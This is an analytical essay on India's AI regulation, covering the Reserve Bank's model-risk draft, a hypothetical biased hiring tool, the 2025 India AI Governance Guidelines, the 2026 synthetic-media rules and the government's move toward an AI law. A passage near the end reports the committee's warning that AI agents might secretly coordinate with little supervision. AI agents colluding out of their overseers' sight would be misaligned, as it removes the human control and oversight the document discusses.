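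A bank might refuse a customer a loan because of a model's output. Under the Reserve Bank of India's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the bank should test such models for unfair treatment of particular groups, before and after deployment, and its complaints procedure should cover decisions made with them. The draft also included disclosure to customers when AI drives a financial decision, according to DSCI (2026), an Indian data security body.

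The draft mostly uses "should", and the Reserve Bank's binding Directions prevail wherever the two conflict. A bank that ignored the guidance would have to explain itself to its supervisor, but a customer might not be able to enforce it. In terms of Singh's analogy, the Reserve Bank supervises the driver (the bank) and CDSCO certifies the vehicle.

Other financial regulators have done less. The securities regulator, SEBI, has required market firms to report their AI systems since 2019, and in 2025 it consulted on principles for using them (Chourasia, 2026, *Can India's Light-Touch AI Regulation Deliver Brilliance Without the Roulette Risk*).

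### A hiring tool that rejects the wrong people

Suppose a software company screens job applications with an AI tool that marks down anyone with a career gap, and a well-qualified woman who took two years off to raise a child never gets an interview. Recruitment has no equivalent of CDSCO or the Reserve Bank, and Singh did not name a regulator for it. Nobody has to evaluate the tool before the company uses it.

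The applicant has some legal protection, because Indian labour law forbids employers to discriminate by sex when recruiting. But she would first have to find out that software had rejected her, and then show that it treated women worse than men, using data that only the company or its supplier holds. If the tool was inaccurate and rejected good candidates of both sexes at random, she would probably have no claim. The DPDP Act addresses the fairness of the decision only indirectly.

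Oversight of the tool would also depend on who bought it. The Reserve Bank's draft defines a model broadly enough to include one that a bank uses for internal decisions, which seems to cover recruitment. A bank using the tool should therefore validate it and check it for bias, but a software company using it has no such instruction.

Gig work in India, like hiring, has no sector regulator to take complaints to. At the conference where Singh set out the sector model, IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI released a report on the country's gig workers, many of whom get their instructions through an app. The report described problems of fairness, transparency and dignity.

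### Whether sector regulators can provide a remedy

*From Brussels to New Delhi* (Nidhi Singh and Aishwarya Giridhar, 2024) made this objection in general terms, arguing that without baseline standards, Indian companies have no legal duty to disclose their use of AI or to make its results accurate and fair, which leaves people "without recourse". This fits the hiring case well, but it is too strong as a description of the whole economy, given the labour law and the licensing of medical software.

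The usual reply is that sector bodies know their fields better than the drafters of a general law could, and there is good evidence for this. CDSCO's table distinguishes a tool that diagnoses a critical illness from one that informs a doctor about a minor one. The Reserve Bank's draft treats even a spreadsheet as a model if a bank uses it to set loan prices. A general AI law would be unlikely to get such details right.

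Sector regulators' expertise is a reason to let them supervise AI in their fields, but it doesn't help people in fields that have no regulator. A country can also have both an AI law and sector supervision. The EU AI Act leaves much of the supervision of banks' AI to financial regulators. India could pass a short law requiring any organisation to tell people when software has made an important decision about them, give the main reasons and offer a human review. The law could leave technical standards to CDSCO, the Reserve Bank and their counterparts. Parliament would still have to decide who should hear a rejected job applicant's complaint.

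## The 2025 guidelines and the 2026 turn towards an AI law

While making these speeches, Singh was also helping to write the government's AI policy. On 5 November 2025 MeitY released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary framework for companies and regulators. The drafting committee, which included Singh, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". By July 2026, MeitY was preparing to draft such a law.

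### Who wrote the Guidelines

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser, and the group assigned governance to a subcommittee. Its members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the technology group iSPIRT. The subcommittee's draft report came out on 6 January 2025, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from public bodies, companies, universities and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee to review them and write the final text. Ravindran chaired it, and Singh was one of its eleven members.

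A fairly small group worked on the Guidelines. Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma all sat on the committee that reviewed the public's comments on their own draft. Four members besides Singh worked for or advised MeitY or the IndiaAI Mission. Another member, Amlan Mohanty, wrote a 2024 study with Sahu that the committee cites. The Guidelines therefore add little independent support for Singh's view where they agree with him, and are more informative where they differ.

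At the launch, Singh talked mostly about process. In the remarks MeitY (2025) published, he called the submissions a sign of "strong engagement across sectors". He said the government wanted AI to be accessible, affordable and inclusive, within a safe ecosystem that "fuels innovation". He did not mention an AI Act, but S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, said, "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible."

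### The seven principles and the finding on a new law

The committee took its seven principles, which it called sutras, from the Reserve Bank committee on which Singh had also served, and adapted them for use in every sector:

- **Trust is the Foundation:** people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it.
- **People First:** humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
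- **Innovation over Restraint:** other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
- **Fairness and Equity:** developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate.
- **Accountability:** responsibility should depend on a company's function, the risk of harm and the care it took.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get clear explanations, where this is technically feasible.
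- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should detect anomalies, give early warnings and use resources efficiently.

Innovation over Restraint is the principle closest to Singh's claim that India was "prioritising innovation", but it is weaker than its title suggests. Read literally, it favours innovation only when other things are equal, so it gives a regulator no reason to allow a hiring tool that there is good reason to think discriminates against women. However, the committee did not explain how to settle a conflict between two principles, so a regulator who wanted to put innovation first would have plenty of room to do so.

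The committee found that existing laws, including those on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime, could deal with many of the risks. It concluded that a separate law was unnecessary "given the current assessment of risks". This wording improves on Singh's "just yet" because readers can see what the conclusion depends on. The committee's action plan also includes new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" among its long-term steps, but does not define the long term in years.

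### The gaps the committee found

Singh had said that existing laws could address "current risks". The committee agreed about many of these risks, but it also wanted an urgent review to find gaps in the law, several of which it named.

India's prenatal diagnosis law forbids using scans to find out a foetus's sex, because some parents would abort girls. The committee pointed out that someone could misuse an AI model that reads medical images for this purpose, and asked for a review of the law with such models in mind.

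The IT Act has a larger gap. The committee found it unclear how the Act's definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate content, and thought the safe harbour would probably not cover many of them. It recommended amending the Act to specify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. The government had still not settled the matter in the summer of 2026, when Manish Tewari, a member of Parliament, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service, what the system does and which provisions apply.

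The committee also raised questions about the DPDP Act, such as whether developers may train models on personal data that is already public. It was unsure whether the Act's limits on the purposes for which companies collect data were compatible with how modern AI works.

On copyright, the committee noted that India's "fair dealing" exception is limited to non-commercial use, so it may not cover much of the copying involved in training AI. It favoured an exception for text and data mining, but left the details to a separate government committee. That committee finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. By October 2026 it had not prepared the second, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

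In July 2026 the Delhi High Court took a more generous view of fair dealing. It refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, as Nadkarni reports, and found at a preliminary stage that the exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. This could make an amendment less urgent, but the court may decide differently after a full hearing. Either way, the copyright committee's delay weakens the argument that updating existing law is the fast route.

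### Voluntary measures, liability and new bodies

For most AI risks, the committee preferred voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. Companies would publish transparency reports and set up complaints procedures. They would also report AI failures to a national incident database, without the threat of penalties. In return they might get government endorsement, free toolkits or access to a regulatory sandbox, which is a controlled trial with some legal protection. As the industry matured, regulators could make some measures compulsory. Singh had proposed much the same sequence for advertising.

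Singh proposed nothing on liability in his reported speeches, but the committee proposed a "graded" system, in which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk and how careful it had been. The developer of a cancer-screening tool that misses a tumour would presumably be less liable if it had tested the tool thoroughly on Indian patients. The committee did not say how far such care would reduce a company's liability, or who would decide.

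It also proposed two new bodies. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The AI Safety Institute would provide technical help. Enforcement would stay with ministries and sector regulators, so these bodies would not help much in a field without a regulator. The Guidelines' annex lists four statutes that apply to discriminatory hiring software, including laws on disability and wages, but it does not name anyone to inspect the software.

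Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab told DW that the Guidelines were vague about how to achieve their aims. Her firm is working on one of the IndiaAI Mission's safety projects, so she is not a hostile outsider. Her criticism seems fair about liability and the action plan, which sorts tasks into short, medium and long term without giving dates. It is less fair about the legal gaps, where the committee was often specific about what needed fixing.

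### How the Guidelines compare with Singh's statements

| Subject | Singh | The Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone AI law | Not "just yet" | Not needed on the current assessment of risks; new laws possible later |
| What to regulate | Harmful uses, not the technology | Applications, through sector regulators |
| Existing laws | Enough for current risks such as deepfakes | Enough for many risks, but in urgent need of review |
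| Checks before release | Regulators should evaluate high-risk tools | Regulators should avoid mandatory approvals unless necessary |
| Self-regulation | Try it first in advertising | Try it first in most fields |
| India's advantage | Talent and startups | Talent |
| Loss of control over AI | Not among the risks he named | One of six main categories of risk |

Surprisingly, Singh was stricter on checks before release than the Guidelines he helped to write. He had compared AI tools to vehicles that need certification, whereas the committee told regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy" requirements such as mandatory approvals and licences. The two positions can be reconciled, because the committee allowed approvals that regulators deem necessary and accepted that uses in health and finance might need extra safeguards. But a regulator who had read only the Guidelines would probably be less inclined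 to require testing than one who had heard Singh in Mumbai.

The committee's advice on approvals is also nearly the opposite of MeitY's demand in March 2024 that companies get permission before releasing under-tested models, though MeitY could again decide that permission is necessary. The sandboxes are a better-designed version of the insurance against liability that Rajeev Chandrasekhar claimed to be offering in 2024. Companies could choose whether to enter a sandbox, and would get "reasonable legal immunities" if they published what they had tested and what risks they had found. The government would probably still need to change the law to grant these immunities.

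The committee went furthest beyond Singh on advanced AI. It warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might secretly coordinate, and that this might require India to rethink how it governs AI. It also wanted regulators to require human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, a firmer recommendation than most of its others.

### The February 2026 amendment

India's first binding rules written specifically for AI came through an amendment to the IT Rules. MeitY published a draft on 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the Guidelines, and the final version took effect on 20 February 2026, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026).

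The amendment covers AI-generated images, audio and video that look or sound real. Platforms must label such content as well as meet the three-hour takedown deadline. They must also use automated tools to check whether content is synthetic, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's technolegal AI regulation a global benchmark* (2026). Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work are exempt.

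According to CMS, the rules are subordinate legislation under the IT Act and apply only to intermediaries. They are therefore not a standalone AI law, and they do not address biased hiring tools or faulty medical ones. MeitY went from a draft to binding rules in four months, which reflects fairly well on Singh's approach.

These rules fit his other arguments less well. Small platforms have to pay for detection tools just as large ones do, which is the kind of fixed cost he warned about. The rules also single out one type of AI output, much as China's labelling rules do, and the Guidelines' annex classes China's approach as technology-specific. By July the government had proposed stricter rules that would require labels to stay visible for as long as the content is on screen, according to The Pioneer.

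### The turn towards an AI law

On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). That month, Krishnan also said he wanted no new law unless it was "absolutely necessary".

For a few months the government kept to the plan in the Guidelines. In April 2026 it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body that resembles the committee's proposed AI Governance Group and has a supporting expert committee. Then in June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the news agency PTI that the country might need a new legal framework, because the current IT law long predated the rapid rise of AI.

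Krishnan went further on 3 July, saying that existing provisions had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He presented this as consistent with his and Vaishnaw's earlier statements that they would look at regulation when the time was right. On 9 July he said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting. Later that month, according to Prokerala, he gave another reason for legislation, a growing belief around the world that AI needs regulation. He cited the recent American restrictions on frontier models as evidence. He wanted "guardrails that AI platforms must follow" but said they should not stifle innovation.

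Of these reasons, the change in American policy and the latest models are more likely than the age of the IT Act to explain the timing, because both were new. The committee had already said in November 2025 that the Act needed updating, and had recommended amendments to do that.

The Guidelines had called for decisions based on evidence of harm in India. Neither official is reported to have cited such evidence for a new law, though they may have had some that they did not share. Legislating before a serious harm occurs can also be reasonable, but Singh and the committee had preferred to base regulation on evidence of harm.

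What the law would contain is still unclear. Anantam IAS's *India's Emerging AI Law* (2026), an exam-preparation article, summarizes an Indian Express report of 22 July that MeitY was considering a standalone statute. The possible contents were:

- limits on how far AI agents may act on their own
- consent for synthetic copies of a person's face or voice
- rules on who is liable for a model
- sandboxes for high-impact uses

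The last two develop ideas from the Guidelines. The limits on agents would depart most from Singh's position, because they would apply to what a system can do and not only to the harm it causes.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused mainly on safety, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also expected industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. The paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", Aryan reports in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026), but Vaishnaw added that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law".

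Patel (2026), in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*, reported that he had made almost the same point in January, before he called for new legislation. An official can therefore support the techno-legal approach with or without an AI Act. On 23 October Vaishnaw was more definite and said that AI's risks now warranted a law.

The paper did not appear on time. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI. Officials may well need time to account for the newest models, but AI will probably keep advancing quickly, and if each advance justifies waiting, the government could postpone a law indefinitely.

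### Singh since leaving the ministry

Singh does not appear to have commented publicly on the planned AI law since he moved to the National Testing Agency, so it is unclear whether he still opposes such a law. His reported remarks on AI since then have been about education. In September 2026 he proposed that the BRICS countries develop common frameworks for AI in education, because excessive use might harm students' thinking, according to IANS's *NTA chief Abhishek Singh proposes BRICS cooperation to tackle AI challenges* (2026). In November he advised children to read a physical book every week and stay away from large language models, according to The New Indian Express' *NTA chief urges children to read one physical book a week* (2026).

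There is no evidence that Singh's departure caused the government's change of position. Vaishnaw called for a new framework less than three months after the transfer, but he and Krishnan both outranked Singh and were in charge of the ministry before and after he left. Krishnan had publicly preferred existing law while Singh was there, and the reasons Krishnan later gave for changing course were about the technology and other countries' policies.
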